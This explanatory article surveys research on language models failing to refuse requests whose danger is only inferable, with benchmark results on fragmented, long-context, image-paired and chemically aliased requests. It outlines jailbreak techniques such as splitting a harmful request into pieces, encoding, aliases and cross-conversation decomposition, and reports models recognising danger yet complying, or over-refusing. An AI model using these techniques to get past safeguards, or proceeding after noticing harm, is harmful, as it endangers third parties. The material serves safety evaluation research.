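# Refusal of Harmful Requests Whose Danger Must Be Inferred

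## What does it mean for a request to be harmful only by inference?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions. Since a model that can explain a medicine can also help someone misuse it, developers add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In its simplest form, the training data pairs forbidden requests with short apologies and mixes these with ordinary requests and helpful answers. People who still want a forbidden answer try jailbreaks, which *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines as attempts to get an on-topic answer to a restricted request by submitting an altered version of it.

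Refusal training works fairly well when the wording of a request reveals the harm. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 among the recent models that often refuse such requests. Refusal training works much less well when the model has to combine several innocuous-looking facts to see the danger. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models on average stopped short of fully carrying out 95 to 100% of harmful requests stated openly in their input, but only 42 to 55% of the same requests when the models had to assemble them from pieces.

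### Explicit and inferred harm

The harm in a request is explicit if the wording states it, and inferred if the reader can see it only by combining two or more facts.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a colleague carries an adrenaline pen, used to treat severe allergic reactions, because of peanuts. Some messages later, the user asks for a chicken satay recipe without shrimp paste for that colleague's lunch. The request contains no alarming word, but the lunch could kill the colleague because satay sauce contains peanuts, a fact nobody in the conversation has stated. An unstated fact that links the stated ones is called a bridge fact, and each step of inference from one known fact to another is called a hop. Recognizing the danger here takes one hop from the pen to a life-threatening allergy and another from satay to peanuts.

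If one word of the earlier remark is changed, so that the colleague carries the pen because of shellfish, the right response to the same request is to give the recipe. This matched harmless version has the same structure but a harmless conclusion. A model that declined here would be over-refusing, which means refusing a harmless request. The request has to say "without shrimp paste" because some satay sauces contain it, which would make the shellfish version dangerous too. Anyone who writes such pairs has to check the bridge facts in both versions.

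The pair also shows why a filter that reads only the request cannot work. The request is the same sentence in both cases, so the filter will make the same decision for both and get one wrong.

*CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published test to this example. A simulated user gives four personal facts, one of them critical to safety, then asks three trivia questions, and finally asks whether to do something that the critical fact makes dangerous. In one case, the user has a severe peanut allergy and a companion who loves Pad Thai. Every activity had to be harmless for most people, so that only the personal fact could make it a bad idea.

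Researchers define inferred harm differently. Chen and colleagues count anything a reader must supply from unstated context, including social norms. Shan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, count a request if it does not directly ask for anything harmful but an expert can point to a concrete risk in the user's situation, a professional duty or a likely consequence. They exclude cases that only very rare knowledge would reveal, which clearly does not rule out the satay request. Fu and colleagues use the narrowest construction, splitting an openly harmful request so that no piece states the whole. But when a second model checked 300 of these splits, 161 had at least one piece that still hinted at danger. Many test items are therefore neither explicit nor purely inferred, and a model may refuse one because of the hint, without combining the pieces.

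### Combining, judging and acting

To respond correctly to the satay request, the model must first combine the facts and recognize that the dish contains something this person is allergic to. It must then judge the result harmful, which means treating the allergy as a danger to life rather than a preference, and act on that judgment.

Each step can fail on its own. A model that never connects satay with the pen gives the recipe without comment. One that makes the connection but underestimates the danger might say that the colleague "may prefer" another sauce. A model can also write that the dish would be dangerous for the colleague and then give the recipe unchanged. Alberts and colleagues saw this last pattern often enough to label it "wrong despite noticing".

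Their results also suggest that the models of 2024 were often able to combine the facts but did not do so unless asked. In one of the harder scenarios, six models passed 51.5% of cases on average when given a general instruction to be helpful and harmless, and 94.6% when told to consider the user's personal risks, sensitivities and constraints. The second instruction told the models what kind of fact to look for, so the result does not show that they would have found the danger on their own, but it does rule out lack of knowledge as the main obstacle.

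Newer models show the same separation when they control robots. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models harmful instructions, most of which looked mundane and were dangerous only because of the objects involved. The models refused 73% of these requests in text, but between 18 and 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. In transcripts from a physical robot, some models failed to identify the object. Others named it but did not work out what would happen to it. In one task, for example, the models did not mention the hazard in any of the 174 runs where they went ahead, although they cite it when asked about it in text. In a few runs, a model identified the object, understood the action and carried it out anyway.

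*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the reasoning that some models write out before answering into risk awareness, risk analysis and response strategy. It reports that models often recognise a harm early but later argue themselves out of that judgment. This supports separating judgment from action, but the paper tested jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't show how often this happens when the harm must be inferred.

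Matched harmless versions of a request help identify which step failed. If a model can work out the conclusion of the harmless version, it can probably do the combining step for the harmful version too, so a failure on the harmful version more likely lies in judging or acting. Fu and colleagues use harmless counterparts this way and end both versions with the same neutral question.

A model can act on this judgment without refusing. A flat refusal is a poor answer to the satay lunch request, since the user may not understand the reason and can still find the recipe elsewhere. A good answer warns that satay normally contains peanuts and offers a sauce without them. Counting only refusals would therefore mark some of the best answers as failures. Shan and colleagues accept any response that recognises or clarifies the risk, warns, proposes something safer or declines the unsafe part. *From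 Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that stays at a safe level of detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives.

### Where the missing fact can lie

In the example, the user stated one of the needed facts, the allergy, a few messages earlier, and the model can still read it. Such facts can also be spread through much longer inputs, as when Fu and colleagues scattered theirs through book text of up to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The fact can also come from a picture or from an uploaded document.

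The other fact, that satay contains peanuts, has to come from the model's own knowledge. Facts like this commonly involve an alias or a precursor. An alias is another name for the same thing, such as a technical name or a code word. "Arachis oil" is peanut oil, and a model that does not make the connection will miss the danger in a recipe that lists it, even if the request mentions the allergy. A precursor is an ingredient that can be made into something dangerous. Grape juice is harmless to someone who must avoid alcohol, but yeast can ferment it into wine. In both cases, the model must have learned the link and recall it when needed.

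The missing fact can also lie in another conversation that the model cannot see. Perhaps the user mentioned the adrenaline pen in a chat last week, or told a different assistant about it. This case differs in kind from the other two because the model's answer cannot depend on the missing fact. If the model sees both the remark about the pen, *c*, and the recipe request, *x*, its answer depends on P(answer | *c*, *x*), which can differ between a peanut allergy and a shellfish allergy. If it sees only *x*, its answer depends on P(answer | *x*), which is the same whoever is going to eat the lunch. Training that makes the model refuse the satay recipe more often when the colleague is allergic to peanuts therefore makes it refuse everyone else's satay request just as often. Better reasoning does not help either, because the input contains no evidence of the allergy.

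A warning brief enough to give to everyone can help, such as a line under every satay recipe noting that it contains peanuts, whereas a refusal can't be used this way. The alternative is to give the model the missing fact, such as a user's peanut allergy, through memory, a store of facts from past conversations. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes how a model without memory mainly evaluates the current request, while a model with memory also weighs what came before. Even with memory, the model still has to look up the fact and use it. *PReMind* (2026) tests assistants on requests whose danger only a stored personal fact reveals, and reports that models built for general safety tend to overlook such facts. Memory is harder to apply when someone deliberately splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and spreads them over separate conversations or accounts, a practice called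 decomposition.

### Harm without bad intent

Nothing in the example suggests that the user wants to hurt anyone. They most likely forgot, or never knew what goes into satay. The lunch is as dangerous as if they had intended harm, because harm depends on what happens to somebody if the model complies, whatever the user wants. Shan and colleagues allow for inferred risk both from users who conceal a purpose behind neutral phrasing and from users who don't realize that what they are asking for is unsafe.

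Much refusal training has nevertheless focused on the user's intent. According to Yuan and colleagues, earlier ChatGPT models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to want. They call this approach brittle, and show OpenAI's o3 fully answering one request but refusing another that sought the same information in more suspicious words. They propose judging whether the answer itself would do harm. This is a better starting point for inferred harm, because a model that checks the satay request for malice will correctly find none and then give a recipe containing peanuts.

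*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, uses the term "intent rationalization" for a step where a model adopts a charitable reading of the user and treats it as a reason to comply. It describes this as motivated reasoning towards a harmful answer. In the satay lunch example, the charitable reading is probably true, but it still isn't a reason to provide the recipe unchanged.

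Harm also depends on who receives the advice. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators rate from 1 to 7 how likely an answer is to harm the particular user, and separately rate how severe the harm would be. Satay can severely harm anyone with the allergy, but the likelihood of harm is negligible for nearly everyone else. Here, though, the person at risk is a colleague who is not in the conversation and cannot correct the mistake.

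Intent does matter when choosing how to respond. A careless user needs only the warning and will presumably be grateful for it. A user who had said they wanted the colleague to fall ill would learn from the same warning that the dish would work. But that user has stated the harm openly, which makes the case one of explicit harm.

### Mismatched generalization

The best-known explanation of why refusal training fails comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two mechanisms in 2023. In the first, competing objectives, the training that makes a model helpful conflicts with the training that makes it safe, and a prompt can exploit that conflict. In the second, mismatched generalization, the model learns skills in pretraining that refusal training doesn't cover, because pretraining uses a far larger and more varied body of text. When a request calls on one of those skills, the model answers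 capably but without the usual caution.

Wei and colleagues' clearest evidence came from a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3% of 32 harmful test requests in plain English and to 34% when the exchange was in this encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it could not read them. GPT-4's greater ability had thus created a new vulnerability, and Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix such vulnerabilities and might add to them. They called for "safety-capability parity", or safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Those models are now outdated, and the evidence for the mechanism was indirect even then because the companies had kept their training methods private.

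The satay request is in plain English and has no disguise, so it is not quite the case that Wei and colleagues had in mind, but it involves the same mismatch. Models learn to combine scattered facts from their general training, while typical refusal examples put the harm in the wording and give no practice in using that skill to decide whether to refuse. Chen and colleagues similarly object that alignment training maps each prompt directly to a response and skips the context that a human reader would fill in.

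Later work has mostly kept the idea and tried to make it more exact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a prominent hypothesis and refines it by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, asked whether unfamiliar attacks exceed what a refusal-trained model knows. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to refuse, then sampled up to 128 answers to each attack. Taking the best of 128 cut the attacks' success rate by an average of 60%. Some drop was certain, because extra samples can only help under this scoring. But a drop this large means the model could often produce safe answers, though it did not do so reliably.

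To explain this they borrow a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns models that meet data unlike their training data:

error on new requests ≤ error on training requests + *d* + λ

Here *d* is the distance between the new requests and the training requests as the model represents them internally, and λ is an error that no training removes. More refusal examples shrink the first term. Wang and colleagues found that *d* was large. The model represented the disguised attacks among the ordinary helpful requests, away from the harmful ones it had learned to refuse. The researchers attribute this to the stock apology, which is so easy to learn that the model picks up superficial shortcuts and doesn't use its wider knowledge.

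*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) supports this diagnosis. It found that training a model to give one fixed refusal resembled training it to give one fixed, unrelated sentence, and differed from training it on safe answers written for each prompt. A refusal learned this way has little connection to the content of the request. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) finds a problem that is not limited to fixed refusals. In its experiments, models were trained to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in drone navigation and office software. They copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teacher much less well than the unsafe one.

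These refinements change what the 2023 account implies for inferred harm. Broadening coverage by collecting refusals for more kinds of request would not teach a model to recognize a harmful satay request by its wording, because the same words are harmless for almost everyone who types them.

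## How often do models refuse when the facts are all in front of them?

A fair test of refusal has to include the facts a model needs to recognize the danger, such as a person's allergy. Fu and colleagues ran such a test in text, using the first 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of 520 openly harmful requests. They gave each request to 15 models in four forms. One form states the request directly, and the other three leave the model to infer it.

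### One request in four forms

Fu and colleagues write *h* for the harmful request and *F* = {*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ} for the pieces, or fragments, into which they split it. They place the pieces in a longer text *H* and end with a neutral question *q*, which asks the model to put the inserted information together but doesn't mention what it amounts to. The whole input is

*x* = [*H*(*F*); *q*]

and the objective that the model has to infer is a function of the fragments:

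*ĥ* = *C*(*F*)

*C* stands for composition. An attack succeeds if *ĥ* means the same as *h* and the model fulfils it instead of refusing. The closing question is identical in every test, so it gives the model no clue about which requests are harmful. The forms differ only in what *C* has to do:

- Stated outright: *f*₁ = *h*. The request stands in the text word for word and the model only has to find it. This is the control.
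- Two pieces: *C*(*f*₁, *f*₂) ≈ *h*. Each piece leaves out something that the other supplies, and reading them side by side is enough.
- A three-piece chain: *f*₁ → *f*₂ → *f*₃ → *h*. Each piece after the first makes sense only in the light of the one before it.
- Four pieces with an unstated bridge fact *z*: (*f*₁ + *f*₂) → *z*, and then (*z* + *f*₃ + *f*₄) → *h*. In a harmless case, one piece might mention an event that comes round once a year, and another might add that it marks the day someone was born. Neither contains the word "birthday", but the model needs that idea to understand the remaining pieces.

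Each form came in three lengths. At 0k tokens, the model saw only the pieces and the question. At 16k and 64k tokens, the pieces appeared at random places in text from books. This makes 1,200 inputs for each model.

An older Gemini model wrote the 300 splits, and a newer one checked them all. The newer model found no piece that stated a whole request, and judged that the pieces together conveyed the request in 295 splits. Leaving out the other five changed two models' results by at most about two percentage points.

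### The gap between stated and inferred requests

Fu and colleagues report a safety ratio, which is the share of answers that a judge model (a language model used to score another model's answers) does not score as fully carrying out the harmful request. These are the averages over the 15 models:

| Form of the request | 0k tokens | 64k tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 95% |
| Two pieces | 60% | 45% |
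| Three-piece chain | 54% | 41% |
| Four pieces with an unstated bridge fact | 52% | 40% |

At 16k tokens the ratio was 96% for stated requests and 43% on average for inferred ones.

Most of the drop in refusals comes from splitting the request. With no other text around it, splitting a request into two pieces lowered the average refusal rate from 100% to 60%, and the harder forms lowered it by at most another eight points. Adding 16k tokens of book text lowered the refusal rate on the inferred forms by about 12 points, and increasing that to 64k lowered it hardly any further.

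Fu and colleagues resampled the 100 requests 10,000 times to see how much the gap between stated and inferred requests depends on the particular requests used. The gap was 44 points at 0k (95% interval 40 to 48) and 53 points at both longer lengths (49 to 56).

Fu and colleagues warn against reading the order of the three inferred forms as the effect of each extra hop. The forms also differ in the number of pieces and in how openly the pieces refer to each other.

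Results varied widely between models. Across the three inferred forms and three lengths, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 78% and never scored below 67% for any combination of form and length. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 13%. At 64k tokens it scored 2% on both the two-piece form and the chain, so it fully carried out nearly every request.

A high score on requests that state the danger predicts little about a model's score on requests where the danger must be inferred. At 64k tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 91% on the first kind and 16% on the second. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before answering, so the problem isn't confined to reasoning models. Context length also affects some models more than others. GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 89% at 0k tokens to 48% at 64k, while GPT-4o mini stayed at roughly a third at every length.

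All 15 models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have since released successors such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Results varied so widely among the 15 that the averages are a poor guide to any one newer model.

The gap appeared in every category of harm, but its size varied. Averaged over models and lengths, the inferred forms scored 33% for the 28 requests about cybercrime and 62% for the 11 about harassment.

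Fu and colleagues also varied where the pieces appeared in the text. GPT-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, scored about the same wherever they appeared, so models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long input does not seem to explain the poor results in longer texts. The distance between the pieces did matter for this model, which averaged 86% when they were adjacent and 68% when they were spread through the text. GPT-oss-20b showed almost no such difference, averaging 74% and 72%.

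### What counts as safe

The safety ratio is not a refusal rate. The judge gives each answer a score from 1 to 5, and the ratio is

SR = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[score(*rᵢ*) < 5]

where *N* is the number of tests, *rᵢ* is the answer to test *i*, and **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 1 means that the model declined, and 2 that it gave a warning or kept to generalities. An answer scores 3 if it engages with the request without precautions. It scores 4 if it includes clearly prohibited content but does not directly do what the user wanted. All of these count as safe, and so does the answer of a model that misread the pieces and wrote about something else.

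One sample answer in the paper describes a software attack step by step and includes advice to use the knowledge responsibly. The judge scored it 4, so it would count as safe under this rule. The true refusal rate on inferred requests therefore cannot exceed the safety ratio, and is probably well below it.

The stated form has the same weakness. Its only inserted "fact" is a request, and the closing question asks for a procedure that the text doesn't contain, so some models may have been confused rather than cautious. When the stated objective was harmless, GPT-oss-20b recovered it only 75% of the time at 64k tokens.

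In the stated form, the model would have to supply the harmful content itself, whereas in the inferred forms the pieces already contain facts from the answer, and a model can earn a 5 by summarising them. Part of the gap may therefore arise because models restate harmful material more readily than they produce it, which has nothing to do with inference. An input that supplied the same facts and stated the request openly would separate the two explanations, but none of the four forms does both.

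Fu and colleagues acknowledge that 161 of the 300 splits still contain hints of danger. These hints probably make the test easier. The other 139 splits come closest to purely inferred harm, but the paper does not give a separate safety ratio for them, which would be more informative than the overall one.

The judge models scored consistently. Three judges from two companies scored answers from four of the tested models, and each pair of judges gave the same score 96 to 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was between 0.92 and 0.93. The judges had an easier task than the tested models because they were given the original request and did not have to infer it. Their agreement does not establish whether a 4 should count as safe, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that borderline answers would need human scoring.

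### Other requests and other splits

Fu and colleagues also ran three of the models on all 520 requests, in case the first 100 were unusual. On average, these models refused 100%, 98% and 97% of stated requests at the three lengths, and 81%, 57% and 47% of inferred ones. They did better than the full set of 15 models at 0k. GPT-oss-20b and GPT-oss-120b scored within about six points of their results on the first 100, so the choice of subset matters little.

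Which model wrote the splits also made little difference. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B wrote them instead, GPT-oss-20b's results changed by 3.4 points on average.

In a check on HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, GPT-oss-120b again scored lower on inferred requests than on stated ones. At 0k tokens it scored 97% on stated requests and 92 to 96% on inferred ones. At 64k it scored 91% and 68 to 71%, whereas its scores on inferred AdvBench requests at that length were between 37 and 44%. Fu and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent, but the results support that only for its direction. With the same method and model, the gap ranged from a few points to more than fifty, depending on the requests and the length of the text.

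Even after all of these checks, the results show that models from 2024 and 2025 carried out many requests in pieces that they would not carry out whole, even though those tested on harmless objectives could assemble them from similar pieces almost without error. The size of the effect is much less certain than the narrow intervals make it appear, because they reflect only the uncertainty from which AdvBench requests were chosen.

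### When a picture supplies one of the facts

Many people photograph what is in front of them and ask a chatbot about it, which is more common than scattering facts through a novel for it to assemble. *F* then contains two facts, one from the picture and one from the text.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) writes this case as *S*ₜ*S*ᵢ → *U*, meaning that a safe text and a safe image can together lead to an unsafe answer. In *U*ₜ*S*ᵢ → *U* the text is already unsafe, and in *S*ₜ*U*ᵢ → *U* the image is. Only *S*ₜ*S*ᵢ → *U* tests inferred harm, and many older picture benchmarks contain mostly the other two cases. *VLSBench* (2024) showed that plain training on text examples was enough to do well on popular picture benchmarks, because the wording of the questions revealed the danger.

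*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (SIUO, 2024) tests the harder case. It includes 167 handwritten cases, each pairing an everyday picture with a question, both harmless on their own. One involves flying a kite near power lines. Another 102 cases were produced with the help of GPT-4o, which wrote 1,019 questions from 2,000 pictures. Automatic and human reviewers rejected nine in ten of those questions, which suggests that such cases are hard to write. The machine-assisted cases were also easier to pass. Gemini 1.5 gave safe answers to 75% of them, but to only 52% of the handwritten ones.

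Human raters judged 15 models on SIUO's handwritten cases. The best, GPT-4V, answered safely 53% of the time, and the median for the others was 24%. Since a model could score 100% for safety by refusing everything, the raters also recorded whether each answer was useful. In a separate automatic scoring, GPT-4o's answers were safe in 51% of cases, useful in 96%, and both in 47%. SIUO has no matched harmless versions of its cases, so its results can't distinguish a model that recognises the danger from one that is cautious about everything.

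*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) supplied such versions in its benchmark, MSSBench, which pairs the same question with a safe picture and an unsafe one. For example, a user might ask how to practise running, with a picture of either a clean walkway or the edge of a cliff. As with the satay recipe, a model that reads only the request will get one of the two wrong. The benchmark has 1,960 items, made up of 1,200 chat questions and 760 household tasks for a simulated robot.

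On the chat questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded correctly to 95% of the safe scenes and 44% of the unsafe ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 97% and 34%, and GPT-4o scored 99% and 20%. Five open models scored 2% to 8% on the unsafe scenes. On the household tasks, Claude responded correctly to 13% of the unsafe scenes and GPT-4o to 4%. All eight models did far better on the safe scenes than on the unsafe ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to answer the question in both kinds of scene.

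Models did much better on a third test, *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025). It has 400 prompts that become unsafe only when the reader combines text and picture, such as a question about drinking something and a photograph of bleach. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to none. GPT-4o's failure rate was therefore about 1% on this test but about 50% and 80% on the other two, although all three are meant to measure danger that arises from combining a picture with a text.

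Two differences between the benchmarks probably explain most of this. MSTS counts an answer as unsafe only if it endorses or assists the dangerous act, while MSSBench expects the model to point out the danger or decline. More importantly, once a model has replaced the word "this" with "bleach", the MSTS prompt is an explicitly dangerous question of the kind that refusal training covers. Half of the MSTS prompts also begin with "Should I", which invites a judgment. In MSSBench, someone who asks how to practise running has not asked whether it is safe, and "running near a cliff" contains no forbidden word, so the model still has to work out what could happen.

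Röttger and colleagues also separate out answers that are "safe by accident", which the safety ratio does not do. These answers are harmless but show no sign that the model recognised the danger, such as when it only describes the picture. They made up 28.5% of the seven open models' answers. For the worst model, xGen-MM, 54% of answers were safe by accident and 14% were unsafe, so it recognised the danger in about a third of cases. Its safety ratio would have been 86% or higher. Röttger and colleagues suspect that a more capable version of such a model would give more unsafe answers, because it would understand more of the prompts.

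They rewrote each prompt as text alone to test the picture's effect. MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the picture prompts and 2.5% of the rewritten ones. GPT-4o's unsafe answers stayed at 1%, but its accidentally safe answers fell from 5.5% to 0.5%. Some of the trouble with pictures therefore comes from failing to understand them, before any question of refusal arises.

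### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later benchmarks mostly try to fix these first designs. One concern is that the text alone may still reveal the danger. *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (2025), a successor to SIUO, has a language model respond to each question without the picture and discards the questions that are unsafe on their own. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs its picture items with text-only versions, so researchers can detect a model that relies on only one source.

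*Think in Safety* (2025) found that MSSBench's automatic scoring marked some good answers as wrong because they helped with a safe activity and also mentioned its risks. The researchers used human raters instead.

*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) uses pairs of safe and unsafe questions and combines two results into one number, the harmonic mean of the refusal rate *R* on unsafe questions and the answer rate *A* on safe ones:

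CCR = 2*RA* / (*R* + *A*)

This penalises one-sided models much more than a plain average does. If we apply the same formula to GPT-4o's MSSBench chat results of 99% and 20%, we get 33%, compared with a plain average of 59%. On this paper's own benchmark, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini did better than the Gemini 2.5 models on every measure.

Other successors put the facts in more places. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) spreads the danger over several turns of a conversation about a picture. Claude Opus 4.5 and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 showed more awareness of risk with the picture than with text alone, but a small LLaVA model showed a different trend. *MCBench* (2026) combines a picture, a sound recording and a sentence, again in safe and unsafe pairs.

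The largest of these tests is Apple's *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), which covers risks that appear only when a model interprets a picture and text together. It separates borderline cases from clearly unsafe ones. Apple reports that the benchmark has 8,187 samples in 15 categories of harm and that eleven models were tested. According to Promptfoo's *VLSU Plugin*, the documentation of a testing tool that uses Apple's data, models often judge a single picture or text correctly more than 90% of the time, but only 20 to 55% of the time when they have to reason about both. It adds that in 34% of errors, the model had judged the picture and the text correctly when it saw each alone. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where models understood each part but misjudged the whole.

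### The newest models, and a rule that looks only at size

The most recent models appear in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, November 2026), an audit that ran seven commercial models on the 1,200 chat items of MSSBench. The audit also tested a rule that calls a picture unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels, regardless of what it shows. The rule works because the benchmark's safe pictures come from COCO, a public collection of photographs, while the unsafe ones come from web searches and tend to be larger.

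| | Safe scenes | Unsafe scenes | All | Corrected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.3% | 82.5% | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 84.3% | 79.3% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.5% | 75.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 61.2% | 78.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92.5% | 64.2% | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.8% | 63.5% | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81.8% | 49.7% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
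| Image-size rule | 93.0% | 71.7% | 82.3% | 50.0% |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 beat the rule. The last column gives results on 88 pairs that Barrios and Barrios selected so that image size gives no clue. On these pairs, the rule does no better than chance. The commercial models mostly scored about the same, so they had probably not been relying on size. Still, training or tuning a model on this benchmark could have raised its score without teaching it anything about danger.

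MSSBench chat is the only one of the six benchmarks in the audit where image size reveals the answer, but others have different flaws. In HoliSafe, the safe and unsafe cases in each pair share a picture but have different questions. A model that saw only the question ranked the unsafe case above the safe one 91% of the time, so the picture can add little. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) similarly found that a model can partly solve each of five public benchmarks from the picture or the text alone.

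The new scores are much higher than those of 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 44% of the unsafe scenes right and GPT-4o got 20%. Some of the improvement is surely real, but the tests differed. The 2024 models were answering the user's question and had to detect the danger unprompted. The newer figures count how often a model correctly labels a scene as safe or unsafe, and asking for that label prompts the model to look for danger.

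Barrios and Barrios tested small open models on pairs of scenes, one safe and one unsafe. In one pair, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B put the probability of "unsafe" at 8.5% for the scene above the yard and 26.9% for the one on the track. It ranked them correctly but labelled both safe, because both figures are below 50%. Across 600 pairs, the model gave the unsafe scene the higher score 88% of the time but labelled both scenes correctly only 40% of the time.

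Two such percentages are hard to compare, because getting two labels right is harder than getting one ranking right. Barrios and Barrios therefore compare the ranking rate *R* with the accuracy *A* of single labels, and split the difference into three parts:

*R* − *A* = (*A*\* − *A*) + (AUROC − *A*\*) + (*R* − AUROC)

*A*\* is the accuracy the model would have with the best single cutoff instead of 50%. AUROC is the probability that a random unsafe scene scores higher than a random safe one. For Qwen3.5-2B, *R* is 88.0% and *A* is 69.8%. Of this 18-point gap, about nine points come from a badly placed cutoff, seven from overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe scenes, and two from scores that are ordered correctly only within a pair. So about half of this model's shortfall comes from how much danger it takes for the model to say "unsafe". The share is lower when the researchers choose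 the cutoff on one half of the data and test it on the other, at between 32 and 45% for the two best models.

They then gave 150 of the questions to Qwen3.5-2B and another small model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, as a user would ask them, with no mention of safety. Both models ranked at least 92% of these pairs correctly when asked for a label. In their ordinary answers, Qwen3.5-2B mentioned a risk in 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and LFM2.5-VL-3B did so in about a quarter of each. Neither warned the photographer on the track. Nobody has published the same comparison for the commercial models in the table, so we can't tell from their label scores how often they would warn someone who asked only about the camera.

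## What happens when the hazard has a technical or coded name?

A request can contain every fact the reader needs and still hide the danger by using a name few people would recognise. Suppose a user says that their father takes a blood thinner, and asks how much 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, the systematic name for aspirin, he should take for a headache. Aspirin makes bleeding more likely in someone on a blood thinner, so a good answer would include a warning. If the user had written "aspirin", the model would need one inference, from aspirin to bleeding. The systematic name adds another, from the name to aspirin.

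As a rough model, suppose each step can happen only after the one before it:

P(warning | plain name) = P(recall) × P(act)

P(warning | alias) = P(resolve) × P(recall) × P(act)

Resolving the name means connecting it with aspirin, recalling means remembering the risk of bleeding, and acting means including the warning in the answer. The extra step of resolving the name can only lower the chance of a warning.

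A model that can't tell what an alias refers to may also be unable to give harmful help, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and encoded requests. A model is more worrying if it understands the alias well enough to help but doesn't connect it with the danger.

Some alternative names don't add an inference step. The name "acetylsalicylic acid" is often printed on aspirin packets, so a model has probably been trained on warnings that use it and can link it directly to the risk of bleeding. Whether a name adds a step depends on the model's training data, which is hard to determine from outside.

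### SoSBench

*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to scientific hazards, many of them under technical names. Experts took terms for hazards from the rules of the US government, the United Nations and other international bodies. The researchers looked up other names for each term, including abbreviations, formulas, trade names and colloquial names. They put these names into request templates, some from AdvBench and some handwritten, and had GPT-4o mini write new variants meant to look innocent to a layperson but not to an expert. The benchmark has 3,000 prompts, 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology.

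The score is a policy-violation rate, the share of answers that a judge model, GPT-5, classes as breaking a written policy. The judge counts any direct help as a violation, even if incomplete. This standard is much stricter than the one used for Fu and colleagues' safety ratio, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

Across 26 general-purpose models, the rate ran from 10.6% to 87.8%, with a median of 47%. These four models cover most of that range:

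| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Pharmacology | All six sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with thinking | 5.6% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 41.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 31.4% | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 83.4% | 96.4% | 84.9% |

Most models did worst in pharmacology. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier safety benchmarks covered this subject less than biology and chemistry, so developers may have trained less for it.

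Claude 3.7 Sonnet violated the policy on 42.7% of prompts when it answered directly and on 14.1% when it reasoned first. The extra hop from name to hazard could explain the difference, since a model can use written reasoning to work out what a name refers to. But it can also use that reasoning to consider whether to help, which would reduce violations whatever the name. Violations rose, though, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 Mini had larger reasoning budgets, because the judge could read their reasoning and counted it as part of the answer.

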